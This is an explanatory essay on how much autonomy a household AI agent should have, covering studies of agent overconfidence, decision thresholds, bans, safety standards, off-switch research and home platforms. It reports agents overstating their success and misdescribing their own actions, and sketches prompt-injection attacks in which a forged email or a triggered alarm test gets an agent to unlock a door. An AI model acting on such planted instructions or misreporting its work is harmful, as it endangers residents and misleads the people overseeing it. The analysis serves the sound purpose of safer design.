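Wang and colleagues then used a separate calculation, instead of the models' own judgment, to decide when to answer by comparing each model's stated confidence with the threshold. On a set of very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the score of all ten models. A household's agent could work the same way, with the model supplying p and ordinary software comparing it with the limit. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score they would have received for declining every question. The separate calculation used the penalty correctly, so the remaining losses came from confidence that was too high.

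Agents with tools don't seem to be more careful when an action has consequences. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one of which the agent should carry out and one of which it should decline or ask about. The agents correctly held back slightly less often when the task involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file (58.5 per cent of cases), than when it only involved producing a report (61.8 per cent). In some runs the agent cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

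Small models, which a family might run on a device at home to keep its data private, have further trouble weighing probabilities against costs. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on choices between acting and holding back, with a stated cost for each kind of error. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. The probabilities they gave also changed when the costs were stated, although the evidence was the same.

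The models also usually failed to notice when a cost was missing. In those cases, when asked directly which costs the problem supplied, they answered correctly only 11 to 43 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised this to at least 93 per cent for five of the six models. Results were generally best when one fine-tuned model checked that both costs were present and another made the decision. A home agent needs such a check because a request like "let the plumber in if he turns up" doesn't state the cost of letting in someone else.

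### Can an agent's confidence supply the probability?

The easiest way to estimate p is to ask the model to rate its confidence. The rule works only if these ratings are calibrated, meaning that about 95 per cent of the actions rated 95 per cent likely to be right turn out to be right. Recent studies have found large calibration errors, nearly always towards overconfidence.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, so a model should accept whenever its chance of success is above one half. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. After a few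 failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even.

These models acted on their estimates and those in Wang and colleagues' test didn't, probably partly because the two tests handled stakes differently. Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes equal throughout, while Wang and colleagues varied the penalty a thousandfold to see whether the models' behavior changed. Wang and colleagues' harder test is closer to the household's problem, because the limits for a door and a thermostat differ by a factor of 250.

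Agents are just as overconfident when they review finished work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 difficult software repairs, then had another agent built on the same model inspect each repair and estimate the chance that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73 per cent, but 35 per cent of its repairs worked. The corresponding figures were 77 and 22 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

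The estimates also did little to separate good repairs from bad ones. Given one of each, GPT-5.2-Codex's review would rate the good repair higher about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, cut the share of failed repairs given a confidence of 70 per cent or more from 72 to 45 per cent.

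Newer models still overestimate how often they will succeed. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. The best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated by 38 and 41. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but can't be treated as a probability until someone corrects it against real outcomes.

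These tests mostly involve hard technical work, and an agent is probably much better at judging whether it should turn on a heater. Easy tasks also leave less room for overconfidence. The best model in the SMH-Bench home simulations completed 94 per cent of simple commands, so even if it had claimed certainty every time, it would have overstated its success by only six points. That is close to the 5 per cent limit for the heating but 300 times the limit for the door, though some of the failures would leave the door shut when it should have opened.

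A home agent also has to rely on noisy information. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that agents become systematically overconfident when they use tools that retrieve such information, such as web search. Old calendar entries and forwarded emails may well have the same effect. Prompt injection makes this worse because an attacker can write an email that makes the agent very confident that the courier is expected.

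Training can improve calibration. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the eventual outcome in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 42 points to less than 12. The trained agent became good at recognising which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Its confidence would therefore help a family learn that it is bad at schedules, but would help less in deciding whether to trust it with the door tonight. The remaining gap is also much too large for a limit of 0.02 per cent.

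A household could estimate the error rate by counting past mistakes instead of asking the model, but confirming a rate as low as 1 in 5,000 takes many thousands of unlockings.

### What overstated confidence does to the limit

If an agent overstates p, it will act alone when it should ask. Suppose it reports a 99.99 per cent chance that the carer is at the door, but the true chance is 97 per cent. The reported error rate is within the limit, so the agent unlocks the door. Unlocking the door in such cases costs $15 on average, compared with 10 cents for asking.

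Requiring more confidence before an agent acts alone can correct for overconfidence, but only if the agent understates its errors by a consistent factor. GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews implied a failure rate of 27 per cent when the true rate was 65 per cent, or 2.4 times as high. If an agent understated its mistakes with the door by the same factor, the household would have to require a reported error rate of about 1 in 12,000 to get a real one of 1 in 5,000. But the factor may not hold for the most confident estimates. When Gemini 3 Pro was close to 100 per cent sure of a repair, the repair worked only about a fifth of the time. A stricter threshold can't fix that, because the agent already reports near-certainty when it is wrong.

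Recalibration is a better remedy. The developer collects the agent's past estimates, checks how often it succeeded at each level of confidence, and replaces its stated confidence with that success rate. Kaddour and colleagues used this method to reduce the average gap for GPT-5.2-Codex from 42 points to 1. But because the model's original estimates barely differed between good and bad repairs, the recalibrated estimates mostly reflected its average success rate.

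A household can still use an average to decide when the agent may act alone. If the agent's confident reports turned out to be right 97 per cent of the time, it could change the heating alone, because a 3 per cent error rate is within the 5 per cent limit, but it would always have to ask about the door. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* supports setting the limits separately. It shows that when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and separate thresholds for different categories do better. Its categories were types of object in remote-sensing images, but an agent's estimates could also be reliable for radiators and poor for visitors.

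While someone is available to answer, the household should have the agent err towards asking. Underestimating p wastes at most 10 cents on an unnecessary question, but overestimating it can lose $500.

When nobody is available, the effect of an overestimate depends on the threshold. Unlocking the door requires a probability of 96 per cent. If an agent overstated its confidence by 13 points, as GLM-5.2 did on average, the true probability would be only 87 per cent even when the agent claimed to be certain. Unlocking would then lose about $48 on average, so the agent should never open the door on its own. Turning the heating on in a hard frost requires a probability of only 0.1 per cent, so an agent that is 60 per cent sure the empty house needs heating should turn it on, even if the true figure is 20 per cent.

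## When should an action be forbidden however reliable the system is?

A limit on the error rate lets an agent act alone once its errors are rare enough. If a wrong unlocking costs $500 and asking first costs 10 cents, an agent that errs less than once in 5,000 unlockings may open the front door without asking. Under a fixed prohibition, the lock rejects the agent's command regardless of the agent's record or confidence. There are five main arguments for such a rule, but some support less than a full ban.

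### Losses that nobody can undo

One argument comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. Flooding a valley is permanent, while preserving it leaves the option to develop it later, so a planner who expects to learn more should be slower to build than one who ignores that prospect. The OECD uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

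Letting a stranger in at the front door may cause a permanent loss, but an agent that leaves the door shut can still open it later. The household will probably know more in a few minutes, when a resident answers her phone. Suppose there is a 97 per cent chance that the visitor is the carer, and that letting the carer in is worth $20. Opening at once is worth $4.40 on average (97 per cent of $20, minus 3 per cent of the $500 loss), so an agent that considered only opening and refusing would open. Waiting ten minutes for a resident to confirm who it is before opening is worth $19.40 on average, minus the cost of the wait.

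This supports a delay, but it supports a ban only if better information is always coming. According to *Information and the concept of option value*, the option value can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. If the resident is on a plane and the visitor can't prove who he is, waiting gains nothing. Acting and waiting may also both cause irreversible losses. The OECD makes this point about money spent on equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. In a house, leaving the heating off can cause an irreversible loss, such as a burst pipe.

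A household that forbade everything with some chance of causing a death would have to forbid both opening the door and leaving it locked, since either could cause one. This is a problem for people who would refuse to give a finite weight to losses such as a death. They may conclude that no error rate is low enough for the agent to act alone, because any finite weight would allow it to do so at some rate.

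### Attackers and shared software

A measured error rate is an average over the requests in a test, but a burglar looks for the wording or the forged email that makes the agent fail, and can then use it again. Suppose an agent wrongly opens the door for 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests, well within the limit of 1 in 5,000. If 1 request in 1,000 comes from a burglar and half of those succeed, the overall error rate is about 1 in 1,700, three times the limit. The $500 figure is also too low for these errors, because each one lets in somebody who intends to steal.

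The number of attempts can also rise. An agent that opens doors for forged emails will attract more of them, whereas a boiler doesn't break down more often because people hear that it is unreliable.

On the other hand, families already accept ordinary locks that a determined thief can defeat. The risk should be measured by how many burglaries the agent adds, which may be few in a house with a weak back window. The argument also covers only requests that an outsider can influence. It is a good reason to forbid the agent from unlocking the door in response to an email, but a weaker reason to forbid it when a resident has just scanned her fingerprint.

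Shared software can also make many systems fail at once. Suppose a million homes use the same agent, each with ten unlockings a day and an error rate of 1 in 5,000. If the errors are independent, about 2,000 doors open wrongly every day, and police and insurers can deal with them as they occur. But the average would be the same if a shared fault opened all million doors on one day after 499 days without an error.

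At $500 per wrong opening, each household would calculate the same expected loss in both cases. The second case is much worse, because nobody can help a million households at once. When only about 500 LockState locks failed, one customer complained of a wait of at least two weeks. A household that calculates only its own expected loss leaves this out, so the argument applies more to makers and regulators than to individual owners.

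However, a ban is also shared software, so a million agents that may never open a door will all refuse to open one on the night of an earthquake. Makers can also reduce the risk without a ban. They can release an update to a few homes first, though this stage would have had to last more than two weeks to catch the Nest thermostat bug. They can also cap the number of unlock commands their servers pass on each minute. A cap does little for one household, but it would limit how many doors a single fault could open across a million homes.

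### Other people's risks, and rules that anyone can check

One argument is that nobody may impose a serious danger on other people without their agreement, even if the total benefits outweigh it. An owner can accept a risk to her own laptop, for example, but she can't accept one on behalf of the lodger upstairs. British workplace law takes account of people outside the business. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, covers sites with major accident hazards and cites a 1974 Act that requires reducing risks to employees "and others".

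A rule against imposing risks without consent, taken literally, would forbid gas boilers in blocks of flats and cars on public roads. Banning an action can also harm the people the ban is meant to protect. If the agent is never allowed to turn the heating on, a pipe may burst and flood the neighbour downstairs. It seems more reasonable to require the owner to count everyone's losses in full and to tell lodgers and guests that an agent controls the door.

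A rule is also easier to check than a probability. If the lock is set to reject every unlock command from the agent's account, a resident can send one and see whether the door stays locked. Checking that an agent errs less than once in 5,000 unlockings would take years of ordinary use, and the maker may replace the model before then.

But this advantage depends on how the rule is worded. Anyone can check whether an agent has followed "never unlock the door", but adding "for a stranger" requires a judgement about who is a stranger, so the probability of error matters again. The rule also has to cover every route into the house, because an agent that can't open the front door may still be able to open the garage or persuade a resident to press the button herself. Even a rule that passes every check can be a bad one, since a lock that always refuses the agent would also refuse it during a fire.

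### A fire behind a locked door

Suppose a fire starts at night, the only person at home can't reach the front door, and a neighbour is standing outside it, locked out. Opening the door in time is worth $100,000, which is low for a life but allows for the chance that firefighters would break in anyway. A wrong unlocking still costs $500. With nobody to ask, the agent should open the door once the probability of such an emergency exceeds the threshold L/(L + G), which is 500/100,500, or about 0.5 per cent.

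At that threshold, the agent would wrongly open the door 200 times for every time it was right, and the gains and losses would balance. A ban becomes very expensive at higher probabilities. If the agent is 60 per cent sure that someone is trapped, refusing to open the door gives up $59,800 on average. Whoever wrote the ban chose to accept that loss, but a record of the agent's wrong actions will not include it.

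One solution is a narrow exception that doesn't involve the agent. The agent still can't unlock the door, but a separate smoke sensor connected to the lock draws back the bolt when it detects smoke. Electric locks in many public buildings similarly release when the fire alarm sounds.

One sensor may not be enough, because most smoke alarms are false. Suppose, for illustration, that a house has two false alarms a year and a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of a fire in which someone can't reach the door. Then only one alarm in 20,000, or 0.005 per cent, is a real emergency of this kind, which is a hundredth of the threshold. Now suppose the door opens only if a heat sensor also goes off, which happens in every such fire but in only one false alarm in 1,000. The probability of a real emergency rises to almost 5 per cent, well above the threshold. A false opening while someone is standing in the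 kitchen probably costs much less than $500, so the smoke sensor alone might be justified at some times of day.

The exception also creates a weakness, because anyone who can trigger a false fire alarm can open the door. A burglar might blow smoke through the letterbox or forge the sensor's radio signal. If the agent has a tool for testing the smoke alarm, he might also send an email that gets it to run the test, which could open the door the agent is forbidden to open. The exception therefore works only if the agent can't trigger or silence the sensors and outsiders can't easily reach them. A loud siren whenever the door opens this way would also put off most burglars.

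In some households, a neighbour has a key, so the agent's help adds less. If the gain from the agent opening the door fell from $100,000 to $1,000, the threshold would rise from 0.5 per cent to 33 per cent, and a ban would cost little.

Forbidding an action makes most sense when doing it wrongly could cause permanent harm and someone or something else can do the job. Silencing a smoke alarm is a good candidate, because a mistake could kill someone, and when burnt toast sets off the alarm, a person is usually close enough to press the button. Turning the heating off in a hard frost is another, because keeping a minimum temperature usually uses only some extra fuel. The case for forbidding a system to unlock the door is weaker in a home that depends on a carer, unless the carer has a key.

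### How safety engineers grade their requirements

Safety engineers faced similar choices long before language models. IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic protection systems such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, requires greater reliability where a failure would do more harm. One method it describes is the risk graph, a branching chart on which the analyst first selects the severity of the consequence, from a minor injury to many deaths. Later branches cover how often people are in the danger area, whether they could escape, and how likely the event would be without the protection. Each path ends in a requirement, usually one of four safety integrity levels (SILs).

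| Level | Chance of dangerous failure when needed (rarely used functions) | Dangerous failures (functions in continuous or frequent use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

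The household's limit of 1 wrong unlocking in 5,000 is too loose even for SIL 1. The agent opens the door ten times a day, so the hourly column applies. The limit allows one wrong opening in 500 days, or 12,000 hours, which is about eight times the rate SIL 1 allows. It looks like SIL 3 only if it is read as a failure rate per opening. The household based its limit on a $500 loss, and an engineer who thought a wrong opening could get someone killed would demand a much stricter one.

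If SIL 4 isn't enough, the standard requires the designer to add another kind of protection, such as a mechanical pressure-relief valve, rather than more reliable electronics. This resembles a fixed prohibition, because above a certain level of risk a single electronic system may not provide all the protection, however reliable it is claimed to be.

British law uses a different test, which requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under a court ruling quoted by HSE, a duty-holder may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the risk and the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, with the risk insignificant by comparison. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that any savings from the precaution, such as lower replacement costs, are deducted from its cost.

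This test favours precautions more than an ordinary comparison of costs does. Under the ordinary comparison, the household's agent may skip a 10-cent question when the expected harm is below 10 cents. If "gross" meant ten times, the expected harm would have to be below 1 cent, and the limit for the door would tighten from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50,000.

HSE's wider framework also sets an upper limit on risk. *What is ALARP?*, by the risk software vendor BowTiePro, describes a triangle whose top region contains risks that are unacceptable whatever the benefits. An activity in that region is normally ruled out unless its risk can be reduced. British practice therefore has a fixed prohibition for the largest risks and weighs costs for those below.

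A language model doesn't fit these methods easily. Under IEC 61508, a system should either work or fail in a predictable, safe way, so the engineer has to define a safe failure. This is hard even for a door, because one that fails shut keeps out burglars but can trap people in a fire. Backups are also less useful for a model, because two copies of it will probably misread the same email, whereas electrical parts often wear out independently. An engineer can't list every input that a model might misread, and evidence from one version may not apply to the next.

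The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings, because they may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can fabricate information. It also cites outputs that vary even when the input doesn't, reasoning that is hard to explain, and prompt injection.

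The guidance allows for AI in the plant. It describes small predictive models that run in local controllers and help keep equipment in a known safe state, while language models typically work in the business systems, perhaps on data exported from the plant. A home could divide the work in the same way, with a language model planning the week's heating and a simple controller enforcing the minimum temperature. However, the guidance is for critical infrastructure, and a home thermostat in mild weather needs less caution than a dam.

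### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

Some researchers would forbid a kind of system instead of particular actions. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond preset constraints. This is the highest of their five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second level, the model chooses a path through the program. At the third, it chooses a tool and its settings, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop.

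The household's agent belongs on the fourth level, because people decide which tools exist and the agent decides how to use them. Mitchell and colleagues' rule would therefore not stop it from opening the front door. They argue that developers of agents on the first four levels control what code those agents can use, so the developers can block communication with outsiders, for instance. An agent that writes and runs new code could create security breaches that its developers never foresaw.

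They compared the levels on 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. More autonomy can bring benefits, such as more help for the user, but they found no clear benefit in giving up human control entirely. Their assessment of risk is an argument based on earlier research, product marketing and industry surveys, and they did not measure how much harm each level causes.

Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. This is good evidence for independent sensors and human checks, but not for drawing the line at systems that write their own code, because the computers that raised the alarm didn't do that. The tools and systems an agent can access matter at least as much as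 whether it writes code. A heating assistant can let in a burglar if someone forgot to remove its tool for unlocking doors, while an agent that writes programs in a sealed test environment can't.

Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help people understand human intelligence and offset human error. Some also expect artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities, to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too. That reply is persuasive if human control has few drawbacks, but in an emergency the drawbacks can be serious.

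*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion but defines a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. An agent that writes and runs unrestricted code to complete an assigned task could therefore be fully autonomous under Mitchell and colleagues' definition but not under this one.

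They also reject a time limit on the ban, since some of their 12 arguments don't depend on the current state of the technology. But they also ask how anyone would validate the claim that an autonomous weapon reliably obeys the laws of war. This objection would no longer apply if someone found a way to validate that claim, so it supports a temporary ban better than a permanent one.

### When a machine gains by deferring

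A ban that the lock enforces works even if the agent would prefer to open the door. Another approach is to design an agent that has a reason to leave the decision to a person. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that wants to maximise value for a person but is unsure of the value, U, that a particular action would have for her. The robot can act at once and produce U, switch itself off and produce 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

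If she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, waiting is never worse than the other choices. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

Waiting for a free answer gains the smaller of the action's expected benefit and its expected harm. In the earlier example of a visitor who is 99 per cent likely to be the carer, the expected harm of $5 is the smaller, so waiting for a resident's free answer gains $5. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) note in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that their main results require human feedback to be free.

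The person also has to judge well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. To allow for mistakes, they assume that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting becomes

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and her answers track the action's real value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. When the second term is larger, the robot does better by following its own best guess than by deferring to her.

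A fire can reverse the result in the same way. If the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone is trapped, opening the door at once is worth $49,750 on average. Asking a resident first is worth $50,000 if she always answers correctly and immediately. But if she is half asleep and answers wrongly one time in a hundred, asking is worth about $49,500, so the agent should open the door without asking her.

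The person may also lack information that the machine has. A resident at work, for example, can't see the smoke in her hallway. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows which version of the operating system the code is for, but only the user knows which version she has. Always asking her yields an average payoff of 1. Running code for the older version immediately and asking only about code for the newer version yields 1.75, because the older code does little harm on the wrong system, while the newer code crashes it.

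If the assistant can tell the person everything it observes, the person can safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, made the best assistant defer to the person less often.

The robot's reason to wait also depends on its uncertainty. If it is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game (2025)* similarly finds that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. These results are worrying because current agents are often overconfident. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from, so designers can't simply make agents as uncertain as possible.

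*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the assumptions about the machine's reasoning. The original result requires the machine to maximise expected utility, to be certain that it will update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability, and to have perfect access to the person's preferences. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may rationally avoid information that could mislead it. Perfect updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine has reason to doubt that it will achieve it. Even a machine that reasons well may lack perfect access to the person's preferences, for example if a bad connection makes it mishear "no" as "yes".

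Setting the lock to reject commands from the agent's account does not depend on any of these assumptions. The lock would still reject those commands during a fire, so the household would need the separate sensors or a neighbour with a key.

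## What degrees of autonomy can be given, and what do home platforms allow?

A household can give its agent considerable freedom without letting it decide on its own when to open the front door. The agent can suggest an action, ask for approval, act unless somebody objects, or act and report afterwards. Researchers have ranked such arrangements since the 1970s, and makers of home platforms now have to choose among them for AI agents.

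### From undersea robots to AI agents

Sheridan and Verplank published the best-known scale, which has ten levels, in a 1978 study of remotely operated undersea robots. At level 1, the computer gives no help. It offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a set time. At level 7, it acts and always reports afterwards. It reports only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10, it acts and ignores the person. An agent that texts "heating off in ten minutes unless you reply" is at level 6.

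Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later refined the scale, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Their paper, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), splits automation into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each. When a carer rings the bell, for example, the agent might check the camera and the calendar on its own and conclude that the visitor is probably the carer, but leave a resident to decide whether to let them in and to unlock the door.

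Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers to consider first how automation affects people, including their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious a bad outcome would be. The researchers measure risk as the severity of an error's consequences times its probability, the same measure used to set the household's limits for the door and the boiler. When risk is high, they usually recommend a low level of automation for deciding and acting. They make an exception when people can't respond in time, as when a nuclear reactor lowers its control rods automatically. A household equivalent is a smoke sensor that unlocks the front door.

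Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role that the user plays. Applied to heating, they would work roughly like this:

| Level | User's role | What happens with the heating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The resident runs the heating and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide up the rooms, and she can take over the agent's share at any time |
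| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans the week and asks what she prefers, but she can only request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only if it gets stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential step |
| 5 | Observer | She can read the log and press an emergency off-switch, but can't change anything else |

Feng and colleagues recommend the first level for high-stakes work where expertise matters, and the fourth for work with many small, low-stakes decisions. They think the fifth level's risks outweigh its benefits in most cases, but it may be justified in a sealed test environment, or where someone can show that human intervention makes the results worse.

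### Why the level belongs to the action

Autonomy scales measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several. On one of them, a system at the lowest level can do a single automated task, and a system at the next level can do a range of them. A lock that opened for anyone who knocked would rank very low on that scale because it does only one thing, but it would rank near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

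The scales also differ on how autonomy relates to capability. *Defining AI Agents* also covers a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, who expect autonomy to rise as systems become more capable. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate choice by the developer, so even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before every step. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that waits for a person to call on it, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user of an agent that takes the lead. A product described as having "consultant-level autonomy" could therefore be either a cautious agent or a rather independent one.

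The scales also differ at the top level. In Sheridan and Verplank's, the computer ignores the person, while in Feng and colleagues', the person can still switch the agent off. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has a third scale, whose top level also lets an agent delegate some of its authority to other agents. Neither of the newer scales has a separate level where the agent acts unless somebody objects, although this is one of the more useful settings in a home.

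More importantly for a household, a single level can't describe the whole agent. Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels with one agent, keeping its model, tools and environment the same. If the same agent can work at any of the five levels, it can also work at one level for the radiators and another for the front door. Autonomy already varies by action at their approver level, where the user chooses in advance which actions need her approval. Parasuraman and colleagues' cost criterion leads to the same conclusion, because the harm from a mistake depends on the action and its circumstances.

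Feng and colleagues also propose that an independent body issue certificates setting the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A developer who added a tool, such as one that lets a heating assistant unlock doors, would have to renew the certificate. But a buyer couldn't tell from a level 4 certificate whether the agent asks before opening the door, so a useful certificate for a home would need to list specific actions.

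The proposed test has a similar limitation. It runs an agent on a set of tasks without a user, then gradually adds help until the agent's success rate reaches a threshold. This measures how much help the agent needs, not how much freedom it should have. If the threshold were 95 per cent, an agent that opened the wrong door 5 times in 100 could pass at the highest level of autonomy.

Setting autonomy for each action has drawbacks. A home with dozens of devices would need a long list of settings, and most residents will probably keep the defaults, so the maker's choices matter a great deal. Small actions can also combine badly. Locking the door, arming the alarm and turning the heating down are all sensible when everyone has left. But if a grandmother is asleep upstairs, she may wake up cold and set off the alarm on her way to the kitchen. The agent should therefore check separately that everyone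 has left before it takes any of these actions.

### Settings between asking and acting freely

With a read-only setting, the agent can see the state of a device but can't change it. For example, it can tell a resident that the back door is open so she can close it. The main remaining risks are wrong reports and loss of privacy, since a record of when the door opens also shows when nobody is home.

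An agent that can only propose prepares an action for a person to carry out. It might send the resident a picture from the doorbell camera with the message "this looks like the carer", and she then opens the door with the lock's own app. An agent that asks first seems almost the same to her, but it sends the command itself after she approves. It therefore needs permission to open the door, and a fault that made it skip the question could let somebody in. When the action takes one tap, proposing is safer and takes hardly any more effort.

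An agent can also act within a set range, for example by choosing any temperature from 17 to 22 °C. The range reduces the harm from each mistake, though it doesn't make the agent more accurate. A wrong choice within the range might cost $2, while turning the heating off in a hard frost could cost $2,000. The range would also block a setting of 215 entered instead of 21.5. However, the agent could still heat an empty house to 22 °C for a month, so the household may also want to limit hours or fuel. A bolt has no range of positions, but a household can limit when the agent may move it.

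Acting after a delay means that the agent announces what it will do and goes ahead unless somebody cancels. Asking and delaying differ mainly in what happens when nobody replies, since an unanswered question leaves things as they are and an unanswered warning leads to action. Let v be the probability that a resident sees the warning in time, and n the cost of reading it. If she always cancels unwanted actions and only those, and the wait itself does no harm, a delay is better than a question when

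(1 − p)(1 − v)L + n < c

Suppose a question costs 10 cents, reading a warning costs 1 cent, and a resident sees nine warnings in ten. If the agent gives a warning and waits before acting, it may be wrong up to 45 per cent of the time when a heating mistake costs $2, compared with 5 per cent if it acts without warning. For a $500 mistake with the door, the limit rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 550, which is still far stricter than any current agent is likely to meet. A burglar who sends a forged email would choose an hour like three in the morning, when the resident is unlikely to see the warning and the delay gives little protection.

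An agent that may act and report acts without waiting, then reports what it did. This works when a mistake does little harm before somebody reads the report and can still be corrected at that point. The report should come from the device where possible, because agents sometimes describe their own actions wrongly and home systems can display an old state for minutes.

### A setting for each household action

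The assignments below are for an ordinary occupied house in which at least one adult can usually answer her phone.

| Action | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the front door | Act and report | An open door may go unnoticed all day, and a resident can quickly reverse a wrong locking |
| Unlock the front door | Propose | Nobody can undo a theft or an assault, and a resident can open the door with one tap |
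| Arm the burglar alarm | Act after a delay | Anyone at home can cancel, and silence often means that the house is empty |
| Disarm the burglar alarm | Propose | A wrong disarming removes a warning, and a resident coming in can enter the code |
| Turn the heating up | Act within a range, up to 22 °C | The cap limits the bill, and the house may need heat when nobody can answer |
| Turn the heating down or off | Act within a range, down to 17 °C | The floor protects people and pipes, and costs only some extra fuel |
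| Silence a smoke or carbon monoxide alarm | Read only | A mistake could kill, and someone near burnt toast can press the button |

None of the seven has "ask first" as its normal setting, but the agent should ask before going beyond its allowed range, such as heating a sick child's room to 24 °C. Asking is also better than proposing for a resident who has trouble using the lock's app but can answer a spoken question.

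Acting after a delay if nobody replies works unusually well for arming the alarm, because the lack of a reply is evidence that nobody is home, which is when the alarm should be on. This evidence is weaker at night, when everyone may be asleep, so the agent should then arm only the door and window sensors. That way, a guest can walk to the bathroom without setting off the alarm.

An agent that locks the door on its own should ask first if somebody without a key is still out. If it can only propose unlocking the door, a carer will stay outside when no resident sees the message. A household that depends on a carer should give her her own key or code rather than rely on the agent to let her in.

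### What Google lets outside agents do

Google opened Home MCP to early users on 16 September 2026. It lets agents from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude, read and control a Google Home. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a connected agent can reach every device and its event history. Early access is limited to US subscribers on a $20-a-month plan.

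Google's developer documentation warns that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. Setting up the connection takes several technical steps, and Constantin reports that Google suggests letting the agent do it. A resident who accepts the suggestion should check what access the agent has set up.

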